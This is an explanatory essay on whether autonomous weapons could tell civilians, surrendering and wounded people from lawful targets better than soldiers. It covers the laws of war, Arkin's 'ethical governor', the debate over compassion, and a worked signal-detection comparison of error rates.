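# Could autonomous weapons tell protected people from lawful targets better than human soldiers?

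## Whom do the laws of war protect from attack?

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in war. Its central principle, distinction, requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians. The law also protects fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. To apply these rules, someone has to judge whether a person is protected, often from far away and in a hurry. Soldiers sometimes get this wrong, and for about twenty years roboticists, lawyers and campaigners have argued over whether a weapon that selects its own targets would get it wrong less often.

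An incident from Afghanistan illustrates the judgement involved. In 2004 a team of US Army Rangers was watching suspected Taliban routes from a mountaintop on the Pakistani border. A farmer had spotted them and, as Freethink's *Should war robots have "license to kill?"* relates, they expected fighters to come. Instead, a girl of five or six came herding goats and walked a loop around them, glancing at them often. The soldiers realised that she had a radio and was reporting their position. Paul Scharre, who was on the team and later worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, begins his book *Army of None* with this scene. By the book's reading of the law, as summarised in Burt (2018), *Book review*, the girl was an enemy combatant whatever her age. The soldiers were therefore allowed to shoot her, but they did not consider it. Scharre later told an audience that shooting her would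 have been wrong, according to Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*.

Calling the girl a "combatant" is imprecise, because combatants are members of armed forces. A child with a radio is at most a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities, whom soldiers may attack only while she is doing so. Seeing an enemy uniform is nearly enough to establish that someone may be attacked, but the Rangers had to work out what the goats were for and whom the girl was talking to. They also faced a moral question, whether to shoot somebody whom the law permits them to shoot, and they answered it without any doubt about the facts.

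### The treaty rules

The main text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions for wars between states. The United States and a number of other countries never ratified it, but the ban on directing attacks at civilians binds every party to a war as customary law. A second protocol of the same year applies the same core protection of civilians to civil wars.

Under the basic rule in Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct operations only against military objectives. Article 50 defines civilians roughly as everyone who does not belong to the armed forces. In case of doubt, Article 50(1) requires the attacker to treat the person as a civilian, but the treaty does not quantify how much doubt triggers this requirement.

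Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians, who keep their protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". It also forbids indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks not directed at a specific military objective and attacks with a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. A gunner who fires blindly into a town breaks this rule even though he has not misidentified anyone.

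Article 41 protects people who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. They include anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The protection covers people whom an attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as out of the fight, so an attacker's sincere belief that someone is still in the fight is not a complete defence.

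Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and is not specially protected. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that they were mistaken. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral humanitarian organisation that promotes compliance with IHL, holds that only humans can fulfil these duties. In its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the ICRC accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks in the process, but insists that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and answer for the result.

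Distinction concerns whom or what an attacker aims at. Proportionality, a separate test in Articles 51 and 57, forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage.

### The classes an attacker has to tell apart

In this debate, a "protected person" is anyone the law forbids an attacker to target. The Fourth Geneva Convention uses the phrase more narrowly, for certain people in the hands of a foreign power. The main classes of people protected from attack are listed below.

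| Class | Lawful target? | What changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformed combatants | Yes, at any time | Surrender, capture or incapacity |
| Civilians | No | Taking a direct part in hostilities |
| Civilians taking a direct part in hostilities | Yes, for as long as it lasts | The end of the hostile act |
| Military medical and religious personnel | No | Hostile or harmful acts outside their role |
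| People who are surrendering | No | A hostile act or an attempt to escape |
| People whom wounds, sickness or unconsciousness have incapacitated | No | A hostile act or an attempt to escape |

People in several of these rows are hard to identify by appearance. Medics and chaplains belong to the armed forces but are not combatants. The personnel of a medical aircraft may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients. Civil defence workers may also carry light weapons, but where there is fighting on land the Protocol requires states to limit these to handguns, to help the enemy tell the workers from combatants. A pilot who parachutes from an aircraft in distress may not be attacked during the descent, but a paratrooper using the same kind of parachute may be. The ICRC notes that a person may also change from a lawful target to a protected person within seconds. Whether a machine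 could follow such a change is a large part of the later argument about surrender.

### When does a civilian take a direct part in hostilities?

Neither the Geneva Conventions nor their protocols define the phrase, although a person's life may depend on it. Between 2003 and 2008 the ICRC held five meetings, each with 40 to 50 legal experts, to work out a reading. The outcome was Melzer (2009), in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, which represents the views of the ICRC alone and binds no state. On its account an act counts as direct participation only if it meets three criteria together:

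- **Threshold of harm.** The act must be likely to harm the military operations or capacity of a party to the conflict, or else to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from direct attack.
- **Direct causation.** The harm must follow directly from the act, or from a coordinated military operation of which the act is an integral part.
- **Belligerent nexus.** Someone must have specifically designed the act to cause that harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another.

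The case of the girl with the goats shows what soldiers must know to apply each criterion. Her reports were likely to hurt the Rangers' operation, so there is little doubt that she met the threshold. Causation depends on whether fighters were preparing an attack that relied on her reports, which the soldiers could not see from the mountain. The nexus was clear only once they had worked out that she was talking to the Taliban. If she had been radioing her father that there were strangers on the hill, she would have kept her protection.

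The ICRC gives a plainer example of the third criterion. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them remains protected, but one who steals them to supply the enemy may be attacked during the theft. The two thefts could look the same on film. One of the main disputes between critics and defenders of autonomous weapons is whether telling them apart requires understanding human intentions, and whether a machine could do it without that understanding.

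Melzer also limits how long a civilian loses protection. Preparing a specific hostile act, travelling to it and returning from it all count as part of the act, after which the civilian regains protection from attack, though not immunity from prosecution. Article 50(1) requires attackers to presume that somebody is a civilian when they are unsure. Under the Guidance, they should also presume that a known civilian is protected when they are unsure whether that person is taking a direct part in hostilities.

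### Status and conduct

Soldiers can have two grounds for attacking a person. Status-based targeting means attacking people because they belong to an armed force, whatever they are doing at the time. Conduct-based targeting means attacking people because of what they are doing, and the grounds for attack end when they stop. An enemy soldier asleep in his barracks is a lawful target because of his status. On the ICRC's reading, a villager who planted a bomb last week and is now asleep at home is a civilian, whom the police may arrest but the military may not attack, unless he has a standing combat role in an armed group.

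That exception is meant to deal with wars against organised groups that issue no uniforms. Melzer treats members of such a group as targetable at all times if they have a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role that involves taking a direct part in hostilities. Others who work for the group remain civilians. Krebsbach (2017) objects in *Totality of the Circumstances* that this gives too much weight to humanitarian concerns and too little to military necessity. Most members of a state's forces, including those in support units, are targetable at any time, while people who do the same support work for an armed group are not. The complaint about unequal treatment is fair up to a point, but a wider test would also increase the risk of attacks on the many civilians who, in every war, have supplied fighters with food and shelter.

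Israel's High Court of Justice drew the line differently again in a 2006 judgment, which Melzer quotes. It held that a civilian who has made a terrorist organisation his "home" and commits a chain of hostile acts with short rests in between remains targetable during the rests, which the court regarded as preparation for the next act. On some facts, then, two competent lawyers could classify the same man differently, and seeing him more clearly, whether by eye or by sensor, would not settle their disagreement.

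Uniforms make combatants much easier to tell from civilians. Article 44 requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while attacking or preparing to attack. Where the nature of the hostilities makes that impossible, they must at least carry their arms openly during the engagement and the visible deployment before it. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article that defends the legality of autonomous weapons, argues that in wars between similarly equipped states, much of distinction consists of recognising objects such as tanks, jet fighters and ammunition depots, and that targeting soldiers requires matching their clothing to an enemy uniform. The article contrasts these wars with ones in which fighters are hard to tell from civilians. It concedes that the division is rough, since some wars between states involve fighters without uniforms and some civil wars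 are between clearly recognisable forces.

When fighters wear ordinary clothes, an attacker has to infer even their status from their behaviour. They may farm by day and fight by night. The attacker would need to know what someone did yesterday, on whose orders, and where the person is heading now, and a few seconds of observation may reveal none of this. Civilians then run a greater risk of being attacked by mistake, as Melzer points out, and soldiers run a greater risk of being attacked by people they took for civilians.

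### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense and the ICRC both use similar definitions. The ICRC adds that sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and the weapon applies force when the readings match a generalised "target profile". The person who activates the weapon does not choose the specific target and probably will not know in advance what will trigger the strike, or exactly where and when it will happen.

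This definition doesn't require artificial intelligence, or even a computer. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, note that it covers landmines and missile interception systems that militaries have had for decades. One such interception system is the Phalanx, a gun that defends US Navy ships. In a Carnegie Council talk, *Army of None* (2018), Scharre explained that crews can switch the Phalanx to a fully automatic mode, in which it fires at any incoming object whose altitude, speed and radar signature meet set criteria. He counted at least 30 countries with systems of this type. He also described the Harpy, an Israeli drone that can circle for up to two and a half hours searching for enemy radars, so whoever launches it doesn't need to know where the radars are.

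Some narrower definitions suit the governments that write them. Britain's Ministry of Defence once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood criticise that wording as out of step with common usage. They also object to the definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons that a United Nations expert group agreed on in 2026 during its treaty talks. That definition covers any system capable of attacking in a way that causes loss of life, which could include missile defences, since debris from an intercepted missile can kill people.

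Autonomous weapons have long been in use, but there is little evidence about how well they distinguish protected people from lawful targets, because most are never used in situations that require it. According to the ICRC, militaries generally use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present and almost always with an operator who can intervene. Mines are the main exception, and states restricted or banned them because of the harm they did to civilians. The ICRC also reports that militaries are now widening the range of targets and situations in which they use autonomous weapons.

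A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a human who decides whether to attack. The ICRC excludes these tools from its definition of autonomous weapons, but they can introduce the same error. If the software labels a farmer as a fighter and an officer approves a strike because of that label, the strike kills a civilian, just as it would if a drone had made the same mistake without human approval.

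### Wilful violation and misidentification

Protected people come under attack in two ways, leaving aside bystanders killed in attacks on other targets and victims of indiscriminate fire. In a wilful violation, the attacker knows that the person is protected and attacks anyway, as when a soldier shoots a prisoner or a platoon takes revenge on a village after an ambush. In a misidentification, the attacker mistakes a protected person for a lawful target, as when a soldier thinks a farmer's spade is a rifle.

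The law treats deliberate attacks on civilians differently from honest mistakes. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, intentionally directing an attack against civilians is a war crime. For honest mistakes, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* cites the Rendulic rule from the Hostages Case, under which a court should judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time of the decision. But a commander who skips a feasible check and bombs a wedding party has broken Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, even if he sincerely believed that the guests were fighters.

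Deliberate and mistaken attacks on protected people need different remedies. Discipline and the threat of prosecution can deter a soldier from killing prisoners, but they do little for one who cannot make out what a man 300 metres away is carrying. That soldier needs better optics, more time or a stricter rule about when to hold fire. Similarly, a machine's lack of rage is a reason to expect fewer revenge killings, but it does not show that the machine can distinguish a spade from a rifle on camera. People can also still commit wilful violations when a machine makes the firing decision. An officer who sets a weapon to attack every adult man in a village has committed one, and the more accurately the weapon recognises adult men, the more of them it will kill.

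## Why might a machine do better than a soldier?

The best-known case for expecting robots to spare more civilians comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose work on the subject the US Army Research Office funded. Arkin (2010), in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, does not claim that a robot could behave perfectly in war, only that it could eventually behave better than soldiers do. His argument has four premises:

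1. Wars will continue, and armies will use autonomous robots in them.
2. Soldiers often break the laws of war, and training will not stop them, because combat strains people beyond what they can bear.
3. A robot doesn't have to be perfect. It only has to obey the law better than soldiers do in comparable circumstances.
4. Engineers can eventually build such a robot.

If all four are true, using these robots would save civilian lives. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin adds that armies might then have a moral duty to use them. He compares this with Human Rights Watch's view that armies fighting in cities ought to use precision-guided munitions.

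Arkin supports the second premise mainly with the history of atrocities and a 2006 survey of US troops in Iraq. He also lists twelve reasons why people kill civilians in war, including genocide, revenge, profit and the wish to punish a population. He writes that these forms of thinking are alien to artificial intelligence. But the list also includes error and accident, and machines can make errors too. Several of the other motives, such as genocide and collective punishment, often belong to the people who give the orders, and would remain even if machines replaced every soldier under them.

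### Arkin's six reasons

Arkin gives six reasons to think a robot could do better, and he has repeated most of them for over a decade. Four of the six concern misidentification.

The first reason is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching man is armed may die if he waits to find out. A commander can accept the loss of a machine, so it can hold its fire, move closer and collect more evidence. This lets its operators set a stricter standard for opening fire, which is different from making it better at recognising civilians. Unmanned weapons have this advantage whether or not they are autonomous. The crew of a remotely piloted drone are in no danger from the people on their screens, yet Arkin himself notes well-documented abuses involving Predator and Reaper drones.

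Robots may also carry better sensors than people have. Arkin mentions radar that penetrates walls, and acoustic and seismic sensing. These would help determine what someone is carrying or how many people are in a house. Soldiers could use many of the same sensors, though, so a fair test would compare the robot with a soldier who has them too.

A computer could also combine data from many remote sensors and intelligence sources before firing, faster than any person could. That should reduce mistakes when the sources are good, but a false report, such as an informer naming a farmer as a fighter, would reach the weapon just as quickly.

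Arkin's fourth reason is that robots "need not be vulnerable" to what he calls "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information into what they already believe and neglect whatever contradicts it. He says this probably contributed to the American warship USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. His claim is about what designers could achieve, since a robot programmed with too strong an expectation of attack would make a similar error. *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how* (Arkin, 2020) repeats the other five reasons but omits this one.

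A machine would not feel the fear and anger that can lead soldiers into both kinds of failure. Anger can drive a soldier to take revenge on people he knows are protected, and fear can make him shoot at someone harmless. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller cites experiments in which stress or anxiety made soldiers and police officers shoot more often at people they should have spared.

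Finally, robots that work alongside soldiers could watch for wilful violations and report them, and Arkin suggests that their presence alone might deter some. This could matter a good deal, because fewer than half of the troops in the survey he cites said they would report a team member for unethical behaviour. However, the robots would not need to be armed to do this.

This list doesn't fully match the evidence for the second premise. Most of Arkin's evidence about soldiers concerns deliberate mistreatment, but most of his reasons for preferring machines concern mistakes. The history of atrocities supports his points about anger and monitoring, but not those about recognition. An early philosophical reply to Arkin supported his humanitarian motive and agreed that any armed robots should have ethical programming, but said it was unclear whether they could behave more ethically than people.

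### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory also designed software to make a robot obey the laws of war, and tested a prototype in simulation. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe the software's main component, the "ethical governor", in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*. They named it after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits.

The governor stands between the software that proposes what the robot should do and the hardware that does it. In their notation, ρ is the proposed action and P<sub>l-unethical</sub> is the set of all lethal actions that would break the rules. No ρ in that set may reach the weapons. The governor replaces any such action with the null response, ø, or with a permissible alternative. It works in this order:

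1. It converts sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, for example that the target is inside the zone where the robot may fire, or that it is close to a hospital.
2. It confirms that the robot has authority to use lethal force, that the attack is militarily necessary and that someone has assumed responsibility. The target must also be "sufficiently discriminated", meaning that the system has identified it with enough certainty.
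3. It tests the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, a force's own orders about when it may fire. If any prohibition applies, the governor suppresses the attack.
4. It tests the obligations, which come from the rules of engagement alone. At least one must apply, so a robot that is allowed to fire but has no order requiring it to do so will not fire.
5. It searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination likely to destroy the target with as little harm to civilians as possible. If the expected harm is still too great for the target's importance, it suppresses the attack.

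When the governor suppresses an attack, it sends the reason to the robot's planning software and to the human operator. If a target the robot had already identified has surrendered or is wounded, the robot signals friendly forces to take that person prisoner.

In one simulation, a drone finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral inside its permitted firing zone. Its control software proposes an attack, as it is designed to do whenever it identifies an enemy. The governor blocks the attack because one of its rules prohibits attacking targets close to a cultural landmark, and the designers have classed the cemetery as one. In another simulation, an enemy convoy has stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor rejects a bomb release that would damage the hospital and finds one that spares both buildings, although it may kill the people in the taxi.

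In both examples, the software applies rules about places and expected damage. Neither example tests whether it can tell who is a fighter, because that information is built into the simulation. In a real war, the hard part of the funeral case might be telling which mourners were soldiers.

The design as a whole also depends on the perception software classifying people correctly. The software gives the governor a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a number, λ, for how certain it is of that class. People set a threshold, τ, before the mission, and the robot may attack only if λ meets it. Suppose that τ is 0.9 and the software labels a farmer with a spade a combatant, with a certainty of 0.95. He is not near a cemetery or a hospital, the orders require attacks on enemy fighters, and a small weapon would kill him without hurting anyone else. The attack passes every check, so the robot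 shoots him. The governor has worked as its designers intended, but the classification it received was wrong.

Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that their research assumes accurate discrimination, which they say was beyond the state of the art in most situations when they wrote. In his 2010 paper, Arkin lists superior discrimination, "especially with regard to combatant-noncombatant status", among the daunting problems that remain. He later lists the recognition of people who are *hors de combat* as a profound technical challenge. So the governor is best understood as a way to act lawfully once a target has been correctly identified. It could prevent some wilful violations and some disproportionate attacks, but it cannot correct a misidentification unless the perception software also reports enough doubt.

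### What the adaptor changes after an attack

A second component, the "ethical adaptor", restricts the robot after something has gone wrong. It keeps a number that Arkin and colleagues call guilt, though they stress that the robot doesn't feel anything. After each attack, the system compares its earlier estimate of the damage with reports from its sensors, ground forces and other sources. If the actual damage exceeds the estimate by more than a set margin, the number rises. Criticism from operators can also raise it.

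In their worked example, a robotic helicopter drops a guided bomb, having predicted no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then find that it has killed two noncombatants, and a civilian building is badly damaged. The calculation gives one point for each noncombatant death, 50 for underestimating the casualties and 25 for underestimating the damage to buildings. It then multiplies the total by 0.75 because the mission is of medium importance:

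0.75 × (2 + 50 + 25) = 57.75

This exceeds the limit for guided bombs, so the adaptor disables them for the rest of the mission. The helicopter attacks a second target with missiles, killing more noncombatants, and the number reaches its maximum of 100. The adaptor then disables every weapon, though the robot can still carry out reconnaissance. The number can only go up during a mission unless an operator overrides the system.

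The designers chose these weights as arbitrary placeholders for a demonstration, but the structure of the score still reflects a choice of priorities. The two deaths contribute only two of the 77 points, and the other 75 come from the system's poor prediction of the harm. On a mission of high importance, the multiplier falls to 0.5, so the same deaths would score 38.5.

The adaptor also depends on the dead being classified correctly. If the robot shoots a farmer in the belief that he is a fighter, and nobody on the ground corrects the record, his death will count as a success and the guilt number will not change. Even when the error is discovered, the adaptor takes away weapons but does not improve the robot's ability to recognise farmers. The designers planned a review after each mission that could add new prohibitions, but they had not built it.

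It is unclear whether any armed force would adopt the system. Arkin told the journalist Paul Hyman that researchers get "little or no feedback" from the Pentagon after handing in such a project, although the department had kept talking to him.

### Arkin's conditions for use

Arkin (2015) would restrict these weapons to specialised missions for which engineers can specify the relevant rules in advance, such as countersniper operations, clearing rooms or guarding a demilitarised zone. He wants them to work alongside soldiers, with a human able to override them while they operate. He would also use them only in high-intensity wars between states, not in counterinsurgencies, where they would be more likely to encounter civilians.

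The last condition removes many of the cases in which fighters are hardest to tell from civilians. It also weakens the link with his evidence, because the survey comes from Iraq and some of the worst conduct he describes comes from Vietnam. In both wars, soldiers often faced enemies without uniforms. If robots stay out of such wars, they cannot prevent the abuses that happen there. Room clearing is also an odd choice for a mission with few surprises, because civilians shelter in houses.

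In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow (2016) grants that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have usually acknowledged, though he still finds something ethically wrong with it.

Arkin supports a moratorium on autonomous weapons, though people often cite him as an opponent of regulation. In his paper on the plight of noncombatants, he backed a call for one by the United Nations expert on extrajudicial executions. He rejects an immediate ban because it would end the research that might show whether the weapons can save lives. By 2020 he was asking governments to keep the weapons out of war until they had demonstrated humanitarian benefits, and said that if the technology could not reduce civilian harm, "then indeed it should be banned". He and many campaigners therefore disagree partly about what the law should presume while the evidence is missing.

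### Does the lack of emotion protect civilians?

Soldiers sometimes spare people out of pity, and a machine that felt no anger would also feel no pity. Human Rights Watch, which called for a ban in 2012, argued in a 2015 report quoted by Heller that compassion is "a key safeguard against the killing of civilians".

Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that their system has no component for compassion, but they argue that the laws of war already require much of what a compassionate soldier would do, so a robot that strictly obeyed them would spare civilians and the wounded. This answer is reasonable for people the robot correctly recognises as protected, but less so for someone like the girl with the goats, whom the Rangers spared although one reading of the law allowed them to shoot her. A commander could order a robot not to fire on children, but only after thinking of the case in advance, whereas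 the Rangers did not need an order.

Heller argues that critics exaggerate the value of compassion. Much of modern killing happens at a distance, and a bomber crew at 25,000 feet cannot see anyone's face. Compassion also cannot prevent an honest mistake. He cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused 50% in Afghanistan. He also weighs the civilians whom soldiers kill deliberately against those whom compassion saves, and points to a list of 20 places where attackers were intentionally killing more than 1,000 civilians a year.

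The first two points are sound, but they also weaken Arkin's argument. A bomber crew that feels no pity for people it cannot see is also unlikely to bomb them in a rage. And if most civilian deaths in a war come from misidentification, removing anger will prevent only a minority of them. The emotional differences between soldiers and machines matter most in close combat, where soldiers are more likely both to show mercy and to take revenge.

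His comparison with massacres is also weaker than it looks. People record massacres, but usually nobody records a soldier's decision not to shoot, so we cannot tell how often compassion prevents a killing. Many mass killings are also carried out as policy. They show that compassion often fails to stop a determined government or armed group, but not that the same group would do less harm with machines.

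Heller also considers mercy towards enemy soldiers who are lawful targets. At Anzio in 1944, British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather in full view, and scared him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant objected that the German would now reveal the position of their trenches. Heller agrees with the sergeant that sparing an enemy can lead to deaths later. The German was a lawful target, so the story does not bear directly on whether machines would kill fewer protected people.

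Soldiers' reluctance to kill indirectly affects whether they shoot civilians by mistake. Arkin cites interviews with 400 American soldiers of the Second World War, of whom only 15% had fired at enemy positions although 80% had the opportunity. Historians have disputed these figures, and Heller cites a firing rate of about 90% for Vietnam. Whatever the true rate, a soldier who hesitates to shoot anyone will also hesitate to shoot a civilian he has mistaken for an enemy. An army that replaces him with a machine loses that accidental protection unless it makes the machine equally cautious.

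### Who would refuse an unlawful order?

Soldiers can refuse an officer's order to kill civilians. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, whom Heller quotes, argue that a weapon incapable of moral judgement cannot resist an immoral order. A machine may therefore carry out such an order more reliably than a platoon would.

Heller replies that a machine does not need moral judgement to refuse an illegal order. Programmers could build in the basic rules of IHL so that no operator or commander could override them, and the weapon would then never attack anyone it had classified as a civilian. Soldiers can disobey, he says, but they seem far more likely to carry out illegal orders, given how many civilians armed forces deliberately kill.

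This would be an improvement if armies built the weapons that way and nobody could change the settings. Arkin's design is less strict. Two authorised people together can alter the long-term memory that stores the laws of war, and an operator who accepts responsibility may be able to override the adaptor. Arkin also lists the objection that the military may be reluctant to give robots a right to refuse orders. An army that disliked the refusals could order a version without them.

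An officer who wanted to kill every adult man in a village could also get round Heller's safeguard by having them classed as combatants. The machine would then carry out the order without breaking its rule against attacking civilians. A soldier given the same order might recognise an old neighbour or a schoolteacher and realise that the targets were civilians. Many soldiers would shoot anyway, but the officer would have to find enough who were willing.

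The effect of autonomous weapons on wilful violations therefore depends on whether individual soldiers or their government would choose to break the law. If a government wants its forces to obey the law, a governor could stop a machine from shooting prisoners where an enraged soldier might, and the record of blocked attacks would help investigators. A government that wants the prisoners dead has no reason to install the governor, and it no longer needs soldiers who are willing to shoot them.

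## What would count as doing better?

If a government wants its forces to spare protected people, a fair comparison of soldiers and machines has to count both the protected people each attacks by mistake and the lawful targets each lets go. Counting only mistaken attacks isn't enough, because a weapon that never fired would make none, even if it couldn't tell protected people from lawful targets. The comparison also has to separate how well each recognises people from how ready each is to shoot.

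### Recognition and readiness to shoot

An attacker can misjudge someone in two ways. A false positive is mistaking a protected person for a lawful target, for example because a farmer's spade looks like a rifle. A false negative is mistaking a lawful target for a protected person. The false-positive rate is the share of protected people the attacker misjudges, and the hit rate is the share of lawful targets the attacker identifies correctly.

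Signal detection theory explains how the two rates are connected. In this theory, everything an attacker notices about a person adds up to a score for how much that person looks like a lawful target. Carrying a long object or running towards a checkpoint raises the score. Lawful targets mostly score higher than protected people, but the two groups' scores overlap because some farmers and fighters look alike.

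Discriminating ability is how well an attacker's scores separate protected people from lawful targets. The decision threshold is the score above which the attacker treats someone as a lawful target. Raising the threshold leads to fewer false positives (protected people treated as lawful targets) and more false negatives (lawful targets treated as protected), but it doesn't improve discriminating ability.

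In the simplest version of the theory, each group's scores follow a bell curve, and both curves have the same width. Discriminating ability, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-positive rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(4%) is about −1.75.

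In an invented example, a soldier meets 1,000 people, of whom 50 are lawful targets and 950 are protected. He attacks 45 of the lawful targets, a hit rate of 90%, and 38 of the protected people, a false-positive rate of 4%. His d′ is 1.28 − (−1.75), or 3.03.

A machine with the same ability could use a stricter threshold, so that its false-positive rate is 1%. Since z(1%) is −2.33, z(hit rate) would be 3.03 − 2.33 = 0.70, which corresponds to a hit rate of about 76%. The machine would attack 38 lawful targets and 9 or 10 protected people. The table adds two other machines for comparison.

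| Attacker | d′ | False-positive rate | Lawful targets attacked (of 50) | Protected people attacked (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 3.03 | 4% | 45 | 38 |
| Machine with equal ability and a stricter threshold | 3.03 | 1% | 38 | 9 or 10 |
| Machine with poorer ability and a stricter threshold | 2.5 | 1% | 28 | 9 or 10 |
| Machine with better ability | 4.0 | 0.3% | 45 | 3 |

The machine with equal ability is much safer for civilians than the soldier, and even the machine with poorer ability attacks far fewer protected people than he does. So if civilian deaths fell after an army switched to machines, this would not prove that the machines were better at recognising civilians.

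In principle, stricter rules of engagement could move the soldier to the second row of the table. He would then let 12 lawful targets go instead of five, and some of them might shoot him. Arkin's point about self-preservation is strongest here, because a commander can expose a machine to that risk instead. But the fighters it lets go may kill other people, so the stricter threshold carries a risk even when no soldier is present.

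Real evidence does not fit neatly into two bell curves. A machine may classify nearly everyone correctly but fail badly on a kind of person missing from its training data. A stricter threshold will not help if the software gives its wrong classifications high confidence scores.

### How sure does the law require an attacker to be?

Additional Protocol I does not specify how much doubt obliges an attacker to treat someone as a civilian, and *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026) shows that states have set different thresholds. According to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, even slight doubt obliges an attacker to seek more information, a standard many lawyers reject as unrealistic. Britain requires attackers to presume someone is a civilian only when the doubt is "substantial". Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France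 and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires a good-faith belief that the target is lawful and rules out attacks based on "mere speculation". Sari agrees with those who reject a single fixed threshold, because the certainty an attacker needs should depend on the military advantage at stake and the harm a mistake would do.

Norway's standard is the easiest to express as a number. It is stricter than it sounds because only one person in 20 in the example is a lawful target, so an attacker needs strong evidence before any given person is more likely than not to be one. An attacker with the soldier's ability who always applied the standard correctly would attack about 35 lawful targets and six protected people. The soldier and the machine of equal ability both shoot more readily than that, so each attacks some people who are probably protected.

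### The effect of scale

Machines may be cheap enough for an army to send them to many more places than it could send soldiers. If the machine of equal ability meets ten times as many people as the soldier, it attacks about 95 of the 9,500 protected people among them. That is two and a half times the soldier's total, even though the machine's false-positive rate is a quarter of his. Once it meets four times as many people as he does, it no longer kills fewer protected people in total.

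It also attacks about 380 lawful targets, so it kills fewer protected people for each fighter it attacks. Whether the army has done better depends on what the extra attacks replace. The machines may save lives if the army would otherwise have shelled the same districts, but the 95 deaths are additional if it would have left those districts alone.

The proportion of lawful targets matters as well. In a town where only five people in 1,000 are lawful targets, the same machine would attack about four of them and ten protected people. It would still classify 99% of protected people correctly, but most of the people it attacked would be protected.

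### Better than whom?

Arkin compares the robot with soldiers as they actually behave. This standard is low in one respect, because a machine could beat the soldiers' record by committing no wilful violations, even if it misidentified more people than they do. Anyone using the standard therefore has to count wilful violations and misidentifications separately.

A conscientious soldier is a more demanding comparison and closer to how lawyers think. In one expert manual that Sari cites, the test is whether the doubt would have made "a reasonable attacker in the same or similar circumstances" hold fire. An army that tires out its soldiers and trains them badly should not be able to defend a poor machine by pointing out that those soldiers do even worse.

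Comparing an autonomous weapon with the human operator of a remotely piloted one helps isolate what autonomy contributes, because the operator is also out of danger and can use the same cameras. If the operator spares as many civilians as the autonomous weapon does, an army could have the benefit without letting the weapon choose its own targets. The comparison is less useful where the enemy can jam the operator's radio link.

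The hardest competitor for an autonomous weapon to beat should be a soldier with the same recognition software, because he can use both its classification and his own judgement. But people do not always combine the two well. Heller reviews research on overtrust, in which operators accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. Warning them that the machine can be wrong does not solve this, and the problem grows as the machine becomes more reliable. He also describes undertrust, as when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* disregarded data from their own combat system showing that the Iranian airliner was climbing. A soldier using the software could therefore do better or worse than either the soldier or the software alone, so a tester would have to test the two together.

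For an actual attack, the sensible comparison is between the autonomous weapon and the best alternative the force could feasibly use. In *Beyond the Ban*, the lawyers Trabucco and Heller argue similarly that the duty to take feasible precautions when choosing weapons would require a state with autonomous weapons to use whichever means, soldier or machine, is most likely to comply with IHL. On that reasoning, a state with well-trained soldiers and good software could not justify using an autonomous weapon by showing that it does better than the average conscript.

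### Does the law require a machine to match human judgement?

Nathan Wood, who researches the ethics of war at Hamburg University of Technology, argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that critics hold autonomous weapons to a standard that is not in the law. He says the principle of distinction governs attacks, not weapons. A bomb cannot tell civilians from soldiers, yet an army may lawfully drop one if its commander aims at a military objective and obeys the rules on precautions and proportionality. An autonomous weapon with poor recognition may also be lawful in one place and unlawful in another, and commanders must know its weaknesses well enough to tell which. Wood does think that weapons that attack people by their uniforms should recognise uniforms about as well as a soldier in a similar situation, but he would allow a weaker system in some attacks.

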